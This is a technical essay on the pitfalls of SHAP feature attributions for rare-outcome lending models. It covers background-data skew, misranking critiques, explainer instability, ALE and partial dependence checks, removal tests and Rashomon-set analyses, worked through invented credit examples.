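Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, measured the damage on simulated data for which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 cases, 1 per cent of them outliers, with 20 features each. In a normal case, every feature was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features were noisy readings of the opposite value. A correct explanation of why a case was an outlier therefore had to give those five features the five largest SHAP values.

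The outlier detector classified every case correctly, but the interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations were wrong far less often. Mixing features from a case near 0 with features from a case near 1 produces an outlier, so the interventional calculation compared each real outlier with many artificial ones.

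The comparison favours the conditional version in two ways. Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution needed to fill in absent features, while a lender would have to estimate it. They also judged explanations by how the data arose. The detector treats the artificial cases as outliers, so an interventional explanation can describe the detector accurately and still give the wrong reason for the outlier.

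In another of their experiments, which matters more for lending, they trained a neural network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5 per cent of the data. The interventional SHAP value of sex fell to zero, while the conditional value hardly changed. The retrained network no longer responded to the sex field, but other fields had taken its place. An auditor who checked only the interventional summary would conclude that the network had stopped treating men and women differently.

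TreeExplainer's path-dependent method is not a substitute for conditional SHAP, although it weights each branch of a tree by the share of training data that follows it. On survey data about drug use, Frye and colleagues found that its results were close to the interventional ones, except that it gave more credit to the most predictive feature.

### Where the skew gets in

For a linear model, skewed background data affect interventional SHAP values only through the feature averages $\mu_i$. A feature with a coefficient of zero has an interventional value of zero whatever the class mix. Conditional SHAP values also depend on the correlations between features, and balancing the classes changes those correlations.

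Suppose the two debt ratios have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation within each class, but defaulters average 2 on both and non-defaulters average 0. In data with 2 per cent defaulters, the overall correlation is 0.07. In a balanced sample it is 0.50, because half the cases are high on both ratios. Chen and colleagues' formula for conditional SHAP treats features as jointly normal and uses their means and covariances. If the model's coefficient for the ratio it uses is 1, this formula gives the unused ratio an attribution of 0.04 per unit in the original data and 0.25 in the balanced data. Balancing therefore makes the unused ratio look about seven times as important, although the model is unchanged.

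Selection can also create a correlation, as it did between low income and guarantees in the earlier lending example. If a model used only the guarantee, conditional SHAP would still show low income reducing the predicted risk. Because the model ignores income, this reversal would be an artefact of the explanation, caused by the lender's approval rule.

A better model doesn't remove this problem. Frye and colleagues show that, as a model approaches the best possible predictions, $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ approaches the probability of the outcome given only the features in $S$. The conditional summary then describes how informative each feature is in the data used, which means among accepted loans if the data contain no others.

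The interventional version would give income a SHAP value of zero in that example. With a more flexible model that uses both features, however, it would require predictions for low earners without a guarantee, a group the lender never accepted. Those predictions are extrapolations, and their errors directly affect the SHAP values of real borrowers.

### An average of zero for a feature in use

An analyst who settles on one version still loses information by averaging. The mean absolute SHAP value has no sign, so a feature can rank first without having an overall direction. For example, if bankruptcy risk is high both for shrinking companies and for those growing very fast, growth may have large SHAP values even though higher growth raises risk over only half the range.

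A low average can also mislead, because an effect may be confined to a few borrowers or because the SHAP values themselves may not reflect it. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, built a function of two features whose data lie on a ring. The function clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring.

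A smaller version of the ring is small enough to check by hand. The table gives an invented model's log-odds of default, omitting a constant. Only the four combinations in bold occur among borrowers, and they are equally common.

| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 2 | **0.5** | −1 |
| Medium income | **0** | 0.5 | **1** |
| Low income | 2 | **0.5** | −1 |

Among borrowers with a medium income, high debt raises the log-odds from 0 to 1. The base value is 0.5. For the borrower with low debt and a medium income, setting debt first raises the average output to 1, because of the 2s in the corners, so debt gets +0.5. If income is set first, the average stays at 0.5, and setting debt then reduces it to 0, so debt gets −0.5. The two contributions average to a SHAP value of zero. The same happens for the other three kinds of borrower, so debt's mean absolute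 SHAP value is also zero. SHAP attributes all the differences in output to income, including the difference between two borrowers who have the same income.

The corners contain no borrowers, but they cancel the effect of debt in the calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, and using the shuffled cases both as the background and as the cases to explain. Every combination of the observed values can then occur. In the example, shuffling raises the mean absolute SHAP value of debt from 0 to 0.25.

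They prove that a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every such combination only if the model's output there never depends on the feature. They also show that if a model with $d$ features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value over the shuffled distribution is at most $\epsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with an average squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar bound, with an extra error term, holds for KernelSHAP, a widely used approximation that works with any model.

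The bound is weak for rare outcomes. With 20 features and $\epsilon=0.0001$, it allows a squared error of up to 0.04. If the predicted default probabilities average 2 per cent, replacing all of them with a constant 2 per cent gives a squared error of at most 0.02, so an analyst could discard every feature and still satisfy the bound. The bound is informative here only if the mean absolute SHAP value is below about 0.005 percentage points.

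The ring is also a deliberate construction, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't estimate how often real models behave this way. They recommend other methods as a first choice for removing features. Shuffling makes sense as a check before calling a feature unused, but the shuffled summary should not replace the ordinary one, because it gives weight to the impossible borrowers that Frye and colleagues object to.

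### Adding direction, fit and stability

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, propose supplementing the SHAP ranking with a regression table. Their method selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features. For each feature, the table gives the SHAP importance, the regression coefficient and a confidence interval. It also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression accounts for, and how much the coefficients change when the explained cases are resampled.

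In a simulation with known effects, 56 per cent of the selected features had no clear direction, and the correlation between the rankings by SHAP importance and by coefficient size was only 0.46. The method always got the sign right for features with a truly linear effect. Kim and colleagues then trained random forests on seven real datasets, three of which show how the measures can diverge:

| Dataset | Selected features without a clear direction | Share of variation reproduced | Average change in coefficients after resampling |
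|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0% | 98% | 1% |
| California house prices | 12% | 80% | 65% |
| Bike rentals | 36% | 40% | 13% |

A list of positive and negative effects summarizes the power plant model well but leaves out most of what the bike rental model does. The housing regression fits fairly well, but its coefficients depend heavily on which cases the analyst explains.

All of these models predict quantities, so the results don't show how the table performs for classifiers or rare outcomes. A lender could apply the table to log-odds, but skew would still affect the direction it reports. In the bankruptcy example, the effect of growth has no overall slope if growth is symmetric around its average. If a few companies grow extremely fast, the best straight line slopes upwards, and the table may report a clear positive direction. The stability measure would also miss much of the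 variation found in the retraining studies, because it resamples the explained cases without retraining the model.

### Can exact SHAP values rank features wrongly?

A more radical criticism concerns how SHAP applies Shapley's rule, even when the calculation is exact and the features are independent. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compare SHAP values with a logical definition of relevance. They count a set of features as an explanation if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take, and if removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

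Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, give an example that can be adapted to lending. Suppose a model flags borrowers who have no guarantee and exactly one of three warning signs. It doesn't flag a borrower with no guarantee and no warning signs. Because she has no warning signs, she wouldn't be flagged with a guarantee either, so the guarantee is irrelevant to her result. Yet if all 16 combinations of these features are equally common, her lack of a guarantee gets the SHAP value largest in magnitude, +0.17, while the absence of each warning sign gets −0.12.

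A check of all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features found that, in 62 per cent of them, Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for at least one prediction. Each function makes 16 predictions, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. Such misrankings affected about 10 per cent of predictions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first in only 0.16 per cent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that they are possible for functions with any number of yes/no features.

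SHAP compares the borrower with the background average, whereas the objection assumes that a feature matters only if it helps to ensure the prediction. Half the people in the background have a guarantee and can never be flagged, so lacking one makes her more likely than average to be flagged. A credit officer can use SHAP to see why her score differs from the average. To learn which facts settle her case, the officer needs the logical answer, because the SHAP ranking will be misleading.

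The ranking also depends on the assumption that every combination is equally common. If only 5 per cent of borrowers had a guarantee and the warning signs stayed as common as before, the SHAP value for lacking a guarantee would fall to +0.02 while the others stayed at about −0.12, so the irrelevant feature would rank last. Misranking could still occur with realistic background data, but the counts for equally likely inputs are a poor guide to how often it happens in a loan portfolio.

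*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) acknowledges another possible reply, that Shapley values for explanations have more than one definition. The critics later built on this point. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé now blame $v(S)$, the average output that SHAP divides, instead of Shapley's rule. They keep the rule and propose a different $v$. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) likewise argues that SHAP scores corrected in this way are safe to use.

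Marques-Silva and Huang found that a relevant feature can get a SHAP value of exactly zero for a single prediction. They assumed that every combination of features occurs, and under that assumption, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' theorem limits the problem in global summaries: a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is zero only if the model never uses it. Features can still be ranked in the wrong order after averaging, and the published counts cover single predictions, not pooled rankings.

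## Testing whether the model really uses the pattern

When a SHAP summary shows a feature pushing predictions in an unexpected direction, an analyst who has only the fitted model can still check whether the model responds to the feature that way. The analyst can rerun the explainer to measure its noise, change the explainer's settings, vary the feature's value and watch the output, and remove the top-ranked features. These tests don't use borrowers' outcomes, so they can't show whether the pattern is true of borrowers.

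An invented model can go through all four tests. The suspicious feature is recent enquiries, the number of times a borrower has applied for credit elsewhere in the past six months. Lenders usually see a string of applications as a sign of trouble, but in the SHAP summary more enquiries go with lower predicted default. For a borrower who is average on all other features, the model's log-odds of default are:

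- existing customers: −4.5 − 0.4 × enquiries
- new customers: −3.5 + 0.2 × enquiries

The lender cannot see these formulas, because they are spread over hundreds of trees. The other features add to the log-odds separately, so they don't affect the SHAP values of enquiries. The table describes 100 typical borrowers, who are both the background data and the explained cases.

| Recent enquiries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
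|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of existing customers | 40 | 25 | 4 | 1 |
| Number of new customers | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| SHAP value for existing customers | +0.21 | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.72 |
| SHAP value for new customers | −0.09 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

All borrowers with two or three enquiries have negative SHAP values, and nearly all those with none have positive ones. The beeswarm plot therefore suggests that enquiries lower the predicted risk for everyone, but for new customers the predicted risk rises with each enquiry. The SHAP values are calculated exactly, but half of the feature orderings add enquiries before customer type. In those orderings, SHAP averages the effect of enquiries over the background data, and 70 per cent of the customers in that data are existing ones.

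### Rerunning the explainer

An analyst should first run the explainer several times on the same model, with new random seeds and new background rows. The exact algorithm for trees is deterministic for a fixed background, so its values vary only with the choice of background rows. KernelSHAP's values also vary because it samples which sets of features to evaluate.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations of single predictions vary between runs. They kept each model fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with a different sample of 100 background rows. One of their datasets was a version of Give Me Some Credit with 45,000 borrowers, of whom 6.7 per cent had serious payment problems. When they compared two runs for the same borrower on a neural network, the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of comparisons.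 The top three features differed in 49 per cent of comparisons with 100 background rows and in 19 per cent with 1,600.

The SHAP values changed little, so a measure of their overall size would have made the explanations look stable. Hwang and colleagues think the rankings changed because many features had similar SHAP values, so small shifts reordered them. This is plausible for rare defaults, where low predicted probabilities keep most SHAP values small. However, the study does not show that class imbalance caused the instability. The leading feature differed in only 4.4 per cent of comparisons on the German Credit data, where 30 per cent of the loans are bad, but that dataset also differs in size and features.

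A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. For one German applicant, the network predicted a bad loan with 94 per cent probability, yet no feature reached the top three in more than three of the five runs. The number of existing credits ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. A lender's reasons for refusing this applicant would therefore have depended on the run.

Hwang and colleagues could not fully control KernelSHAP's internal sampling, so the variation does not come from the background rows alone. Their figures are also for single cases. Averaging over many cases in a global summary removes some of this noise but not all, because every explained case shares the same background. If the background sample contains too many new customers, the SHAP values of all borrowers shift together.

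In the enquiries example, if a share $q$ of the background are new customers, each extra enquiry changes a new customer's SHAP value by $-0.1+0.3q$. At the true share of 30 per cent, the change is −0.01. With 100 randomly drawn background rows, about one draw in five contains at least 34 new customers, which makes the change positive. With 1,000 rows, the change is positive in about one draw in a hundred. For existing customers, each enquiry changes the SHAP value by $-0.4+0.3q$, which stays close to −0.31 in every draw. Noise from sampling the background may explain the slight downward trend among new customers, but it can't explain the strong one among existing customers.

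#### Comparing a change with the noise

The variation between reruns is also a baseline for judging other changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict whether people earned over $50,000, then kept the forest fixed and rounded age into 3, 5 or 10 bands. Patel compared the resulting change in the importance of age with a noise floor, the change from rerunning the explainer on unrounded data.

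The change in KernelSHAP's value for age was 2.4 to 59 times the noise floor, depending on how Patel drew the bands. LIME's value for age changed in all six versions, but the change exceeded LIME's own noise in only two. In the other four, a user comparing two single LIME runs could not have told the change from noise, but an analyst without the noise floor would have reported it as an effect of rounding.

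Patel seems to have used the same 40 background rows throughout. If so, the noise floor for SHAP leaves out the variation from drawing new rows, and a lender that draws a new background for each report needs a higher floor. The rankings barely changed in this study, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same in every version. Hwang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with small changes in the values and large ones in the rankings. An analyst should therefore measure noise in whatever the reader will use, whether the size of a value, its rank or its direction.

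Even a perfectly repeatable explanation can be wrong. As Patel notes, an explainer that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable. In the enquiries example, a larger background makes the plot more stable but does not correct the direction for new customers.

### Changing the settings on purpose

Drawing another 100 rows from the same borrowers changes only the sampling noise in the SHAP values, whereas switching to a balanced background changes what those values measure about the same model.

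The direction of the dots for new customers depends heavily on the background:

| Background data | New customers in the background | Change in SHAP value per enquiry, new customers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical borrowers | 30% | −0.01 |
| Half defaulters, half non-defaulters | 48% | +0.04 |
| New customers only | 100% | +0.20 |

The balanced background contains more new customers because, according to the model, they make up about two thirds of defaulters. Without interactions, changing the background would shift all the dots by the same amount without changing their trend. Here the trend changes, which suggests that enquiries interact with another feature. The analyst should look for that feature before interpreting the effect of enquiries.

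Changing the explained cases can also reveal such an interaction. With the typical background, separate plots show a steep downward trend for existing customers and an almost flat one for new customers. Switching between log-odds and probabilities is less helpful, because the conversion creates apparent interactions of its own.

Some methods for reducing noise also change the data that SHAP compares predictions against. K-Means, for example, condenses the training data into a few representative rows. Hwang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the variation between runs on Give Me Some Credit, but in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the top three features differed from those obtained with all the training data as background. For a decision tree, they differed in 89 per cent of comparisons with K-Means and only 6 per cent with randomly drawn rows.

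### Moving the feature

The most direct test leaves SHAP out. The analyst changes a borrower's number of enquiries, keeps everything else fixed and records the model's output. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing the result as one curve per borrower, called an individual conditional expectation curve. If $f$ is the model, $z$ is the value given to the feature and $r_i$ stands for borrower $i$'s other features, the curve is

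$$h_i(z)=f(z,r_i)$$

Partial dependence is the average of these curves over $n$ borrowers:

$$\mathrm{PD}(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(z,r_i)$$

Goldstein and colleagues introduced the individual curves because an average can hide opposite responses. Here, the curves for existing customers fall by 0.4 per enquiry, those for new customers rise by 0.2, and their average, the partial dependence curve, falls by 0.22. An analyst who drew only the average would miss the rise for new customers and wrongly confirm the SHAP summary.

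Partial dependence can change direction with the output scale. On the log-odds scale, the curve falls by 0.66 between zero and three enquiries. On the probability scale, with the other features at their averages, it rises from 1.65 to 1.80 per cent. New customers have a higher predicted risk, so their probabilities change more, and their rise outweighs the fall among existing customers. The individual curves keep the same direction on both scales, because a borrower's probability always rises when their log-odds rise.

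#### Borrowers with unlikely combinations

Both kinds of curve require predictions for combinations of features that few borrowers may have. Only one existing customer in 70 has three enquiries, but partial dependence at that value averages predictions for all existing customers as if each had three. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) warns that when features are correlated, partial dependence relies on predictions far outside the training data and can become unreliable. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) therefore recommends partial dependence and individual curves only for independent features, and few pairs of credit features are independent.

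An alternative is a marginal plot, which averages the actual predictions for borrowers with each number of enquiries, from zero to three. *RHALE* (2023) explains that this kind of plot attributes the combined effect of several features to one. Most borrowers with three enquiries are new customers, who start with a higher predicted risk, so the plot would attribute that higher risk to the enquiries as well.

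Apley's solution is called accumulated local effects. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals, with edges $z_0,z_1,\ldots,z_K$. For the $n_j$ borrowers in interval $j$, the analyst moves the feature from the lower edge to the upper one and averages the change in output. Adding up these averages gives the curve:

$$\mathrm{ALE}(z_k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in I_j}\bigl[f(z_j,r_i)-f(z_{j-1},r_i)\bigr]$$

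Here $I_j$ is the set of borrowers in the interval. Programs usually subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero. In the next table, every curve instead equals zero when there are no enquiries, so each entry shows the change in log-odds from that point.

| Recent enquiries | Existing customer | New customer | Partial dependence | Accumulated local effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
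| 1 | −0.40 | +0.20 | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| 2 | −0.80 | +0.40 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| 3 | −1.20 | +0.60 | −0.66 | −0.15 |

The accumulated curve falls at first because most borrowers with zero or one enquiry are existing customers. It then rises because 12 of the 13 borrowers with three enquiries are new. The curve correctly shows that, among people who make many enquiries, one more usually raises the predicted risk. But it mixes the two groups in different proportions at each step, and neither group's predicted risk follows it. The lender still needs the individual curves, separated by customer type.

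Those curves also show that the odd pattern has much less data behind it beyond one enquiry. Of every 100 borrowers, 65 are existing customers with zero or one enquiry, the group behind the first fall in predicted risk, and only five are existing customers with two or more. The model predicts an even lower risk for existing customers with three enquiries, but it had almost no such borrowers to learn from, so that part of the line may be extrapolation.

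#### When accumulated local effects are unreliable

Accumulated local effects need enough borrowers in each interval. If 3 of the 13 borrowers with three enquiries were existing customers instead of 1, the last step of the curve would be +0.06 instead of +0.15. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the sampling error depends on the number of cases per interval, whereas the corresponding error of partial dependence depends on the total number of cases. Ignoring vertical shifts of the curves, both errors come only from the feature's interactions.

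The difference appeared in a test with simulated data and a well-tuned XGBoost model. One version used the same 1,250 cases to train the model and draw the curves, while another used 1,000 cases for training and the other 250 for the curves. For a feature with interactions, the variance of the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve was nearly three times as high in the second version, but the variance of the partial dependence curve was less than a third higher. The ALE curve had about 100 intervals, so the 250 cases averaged fewer than three per interval.

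Heiß and colleagues conclude that drawing the curves from training data is usually safe and often better than using a small test set. They did not study training data whose mix differs from that of the cases of interest, which they leave to future work, so a lender that balanced its training data should not rely on this advice. It can instead draw the curves from a large sample of ordinary applicants, since this test does not require known outcomes.

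Using fewer, wider intervals puts more borrowers in each, but moves them further from their actual values and brings back the unlikely combinations of values. *DALE* (2022) avoids this by using the model's slope at each borrower's actual position. This requires a model with useful slopes, which a boosted-tree model lacks because its predictions change in steps, making the slope zero almost everywhere.

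Strong correlation between features makes even an accurate curve hard to interpret. In one of DALE's examples, two features always have the same value, but accumulated local effects describe what happens when only one of them changes, which is impossible in a real case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) recommends plotting both features together in such cases. For a company's two debt ratios, a joint plot would show how the model responds to the combinations that companies actually have.

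### Removing the top-ranked features

A removal test, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on Lending Club loans, checks the feature ranking by replacing a borrower's most important features with neutral values and measuring how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is right, removing high-ranked features should change the prediction more than removing low-ranked ones.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, applied such a test to models of malnutrition in Madagascar. They had only 253 records with 83 features, and four classes, the smallest of which had 3 records. For each of 30 test records they removed the top 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 features, replacing each with its average. The score for removing $k$ features was

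$$F_k=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus k})|}{|f(x)|}$$

where $x_{\setminus k}$ is the record after the removal. (They add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) For XGBoost with SHAP, the average score was about 0.620 at every stage. Removing three features changed the prediction by 38 per cent on average, and removing 82 changed it by the same amount.

Ralinirina and colleagues attribute the flat score to an overconfident model and conclude that the score can no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones. The conclusion is right, but overconfidence is only one possible cause. Suppose one feature decides almost every prediction and SHAP ranks it first. Removing the top three features then changes the prediction as much as possible, and the score stays flat even though the ranking is excellent. The score would also stay flat if removing any three features had the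 same effect, but then the ranking would be worthless.

To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs to remove three random features in one test and the three lowest-ranked features in another. If the random removals also gave 0.620, the ranking would have no support. If they gave 0.95, the top features would clearly matter more. Ralinirina and colleagues report neither comparison. They mention that SHAP gave every feature a value of zero for some records, so the "top three" for those records were arbitrary.

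They also interpret the score in the wrong direction. They say that a score near 1 means that removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction, but the formula gives 1 when the prediction does not change. For a neural network explained with LIME, removing the top three features gave a score of 0.984. They take this as proof that the three features matter, but the prediction changed by less than 2 per cent.

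The formula also works poorly when defaults are rare. If removing a feature raises a borrower's predicted probability from 1 to 3 per cent, the change is twice the original prediction and the score is −1. The same two-point increase from 50 to 52 per cent gives a score of 0.96. A few safe borrowers could therefore dominate the average. Measuring the change in log-odds avoids dividing by a tiny probability.

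#### Tests across equally accurate models

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) includes the kinds of comparison that the Madagascar study lacked. Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers use it to check programs whose correct output nobody knows. They change an input and check whether the output changes as it should. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on a dataset of Californian house prices and another 85 on a dataset of wine quality. They kept the models whose squared error was within 15 per cent of the best, 16 for houses and 27 for wine.

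They tested five expectations about SHAP and LIME on 50 cases from each dataset. These are the results for SHAP:

| Expectation | Violations, houses | Violations, wine |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models share a top feature, shifting it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 66% |
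| Shifting a feature with almost no importance changes neither prediction nor explanation much | 33% | 28% |
| Shifting the top two features changes the prediction in proportion to their importance | 51% | 70% |

SHAP's rankings contained some information about which features mattered. The correlation between a feature's importance and the effect of shifting it averaged 0.63 for houses and 0.29 for wine, compared with about zero when importance was assigned at random. A test that removed features from the top and bottom of the ranking also supported SHAP, more strongly for houses than for wine. But a quarter to a third of the features that SHAP rated nearly irrelevant still mattered when shifted.

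When two equally accurate models had different top features, the difference usually did not match how the models behaved. This applied to only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons. LIME named the same top feature for almost every model, but Spieker and colleagues point out that this may be because LIME fails to show real differences between them.

Some of these violations occur even when the SHAP values are correct. Suppose a linear model has two features with background averages of 0 and coefficients of 1 and 0.2. A borrower with values of 0.1 and 2 has SHAP values of 0.1 and 0.4, so the second feature ranks higher. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by only 0.2, which violates the first expectation. SHAP measures the distance from the background, while a fixed shift measures sensitivity around the borrower's current value. Spieker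 and colleagues accept that a violation calls for investigation and does not prove that the explainer failed. Neither dataset involves classes, so violation rates may differ for rare defaults.

A fairer removal test for SHAP replaces features with values from the same background data that SHAP used. For yes/no features, drawing actual values is better than using averages, since a borrower either is or isn't a new customer. The test still creates unlikely combinations of feature values, as partial dependence does.

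In the enquiries example, replacing each borrower's enquiries with the background average of 0.98 changes the log-odds by 0.26 on average. If replacing a randomly chosen feature changes them by 0.09, and replacing the lowest-ranked one by 0.01, the model clearly uses enquiries. The average doesn't show the direction of the changes, so the lender should also look at the signed changes. For a new customer with three enquiries, the replacement lowers the log-odds by 0.40, so her enquiries had raised her predicted risk, although her SHAP value of −0.12 suggests that they lowered it.

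In this model, enquiries lower predicted default risk only for existing customers and raise it for new ones. The fall in predicted risk beyond one enquiry is based on very few borrowers. Existing customers who shop around may be safer, or the lender may have kept only the safe ones. Further tests of the model alone could not distinguish between these explanations.

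## Testing whether the pattern exists beyond the training sample

A model may use a feature in an odd way because of how the analyst mixed the training data, chance, which borrowers the lender accepted, or how borrowers really behave. Retraining the model can separate the first two causes from the last two. To tell the lender's selection from real borrower behaviour, the analyst needs loans from outside the training sample.

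### Crossing the training mix with the explained cases

Analysts who balance their data often compare a model trained and explained on the original class mix with one trained and explained on the balanced mix. If the SHAP summaries differ, the cause could be either the training data or the cases being explained. A crossed design separates the two by training one model on each mix and explaining both models on both mixes. The background data and output scale stay the same, and the explained cases are loans that neither model saw in training.

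This example uses the same invented rates of past arrears as before, 10 per cent among non-defaulters and 30 per cent among defaulters. It assumes that arrears add 1.35 to the log-odds in the model trained on the original mix and 0.90 in the model trained on the balanced mix, regardless of the other features. The background is typical borrowers, 10.4 per cent of whom have arrears. The table gives the mean absolute SHAP value of arrears.

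| Training mix | Explained cases: 2% defaulters | Explained cases: 50% defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| 2% defaulters | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 50% defaulters | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Changing only the model (down a column) lowers the value by a third. Changing only the explained cases (along a row) raises it by about 40 per cent, because more of the cases in the right column have arrears. An analyst who compared only the top left cell (0.25) with the bottom right (0.24) would conclude that balancing had changed almost nothing.

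The analyst can study direction by filling the table with the difference in average SHAP value between borrowers with and without arrears. This difference is 1.35 in both cells of the first row and 0.90 in both cells of the second. If it changed along a row, the effect of arrears would depend on another feature, as the effect of enquiries depends on customer type.

*ShapShift* (2026) explains the change along a row in more detail. It keeps the model fixed and divides the change in the average prediction among changes in the make-up of the data, such as the share of applicants with a job and the share of low earners among them. In the example, the share with arrears grows from 10.4 to 20 per cent, which raises the first model's average log-odds by 0.13. The method does not explain the SHAP ranking.

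If an odd direction appears only in the second row, balancing probably produced it. If it appears in both rows, balancing is not the cause, but selection still might be the cause, because both models learned from loans that passed the same approval rule.

### Keeping the number of defaulters constant

The difference between 1.35 and 0.90 could also be noise, since any two training samples give somewhat different models. In *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, Allison (2012) attributes the difficulty with rare outcomes to the number of cases rather than their share.

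An analyst can separate the effect of the class mix from sampling noise by fixing the number of defaulters and changing only the number of non-defaulters. For example, the analyst draws 200 defaulters, trains one model on them with 200 non-defaulters and another on the same 200 with 9,800 non-defaulters, and records the difference between the explanations. The average difference over 25 such draws estimates the effect of the class mix, and the spread among models trained on the same mix shows the sampling noise.

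Adding non-defaulters makes defaults rarer but also gives the model more data, so noise should decrease. If the explanations still become less stable, the reason can't be a shortage of defaulters, whereas a shortage of cases in the rarer class could explain the instability in the lung cancer study by Rai and colleagues.

*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) used a similar design to test measures of predictive performance. In its simulations, the share of positive cases fell from one in a hundred to one in a million, while the number of positive cases stayed at 100 in most settings and was 20 where positives were rarest.

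Keeping the number of defaulters constant may still leave too few to learn a particular pattern. *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022) notes that minority classes often consist of several small groups. A sample of 200 defaulters might include only five existing customers with many enquiries, and the model would have to learn the effect of enquiries in that group from those five.

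### Models that predict equally well

Very different models trained on the same loans can predict almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type whose error exceeds that of a reference model by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how much the models in this set need a feature. For one model $f$, they define model reliance as

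$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\text{expected error of } f \text{ with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected error of } f}$$

Scrambling a feature gives each case the value of another case chosen at random. A reliance of 1 means the error stays the same, and 2 means it doubles. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set. If the range for enquiries runs from 1.0 to 1.6, at least one good model does not rely on them, whereas a range that starts at 1.3 means every good model does.

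The range can also be evidence about the world, but only on the assumption that at least one good model relies on the feature as much as the process that produced the data does. Fisher and colleagues present this assumption as a hope, and nothing in the sample guarantees it.

Model reliance has no sign, so it can't show whether enquiries raise or lower risk. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) keep the sign of a SHAP value only if it is the same in all good models. In a simulation, they trained five neural networks on data with four features, one of which had no effect. For the case they explained, the three real features had positive SHAP values in all five networks, but the sign of the fourth varied. Four networks also ranked the second feature above the first, while the network that didn't had the second-lowest error. A majority vote would have produced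 a false ranking, because the true formula treated the two features identically.

Laberge and colleagues also examined a model of house prices. The cheapest house had no garage, and in the best-fitting model this lowered its predicted price. The sign of this effect varied among models whose error was at most $200 higher, so they left the garage out of the explanation.

For linear regressions judged by squared error, the amount of disagreement follows from their equations. If the tolerance allows an extra mean squared error of $\Delta$, the coefficient of one of two features can move from its best value by up to

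$$\frac{\sqrt{\Delta}}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation and $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. With a correlation of 0.8, as for the two debt ratios in the earlier bankruptcy example, the range is two thirds wider than with no correlation. A modest coefficient can then have either sign among good models.

The choice of error measure matters when defaults are rare. For classifiers, Laberge and colleagues count wrong classifications. If 2 per cent of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. If the best model is wrong 1.8 per cent of the time and the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points, the model that always predicts repayment counts as good. It uses no features, so no feature has a direction of effect that all good models share. A measure based on predicted probabilities, such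 as log loss, makes it easier to set a tolerance that excludes this model.

Balancing may increase disagreement between good models. Cavus and Biecek (2024), in *An Experimental Study on the Rashomon Effect of Balancing Methods*, applied four balancing methods to 20 imbalanced datasets. After balancing, models with nearly equal accuracy more often gave conflicting predictions for the same case, and partial balancing did not solve this. They found no significant change in how much the models' feature importance rankings differed. That finding is weak because their formula uses the highest rank correlation with the reference model, which measures the most similar ranking and not the greatest disagreement, as they describe it.

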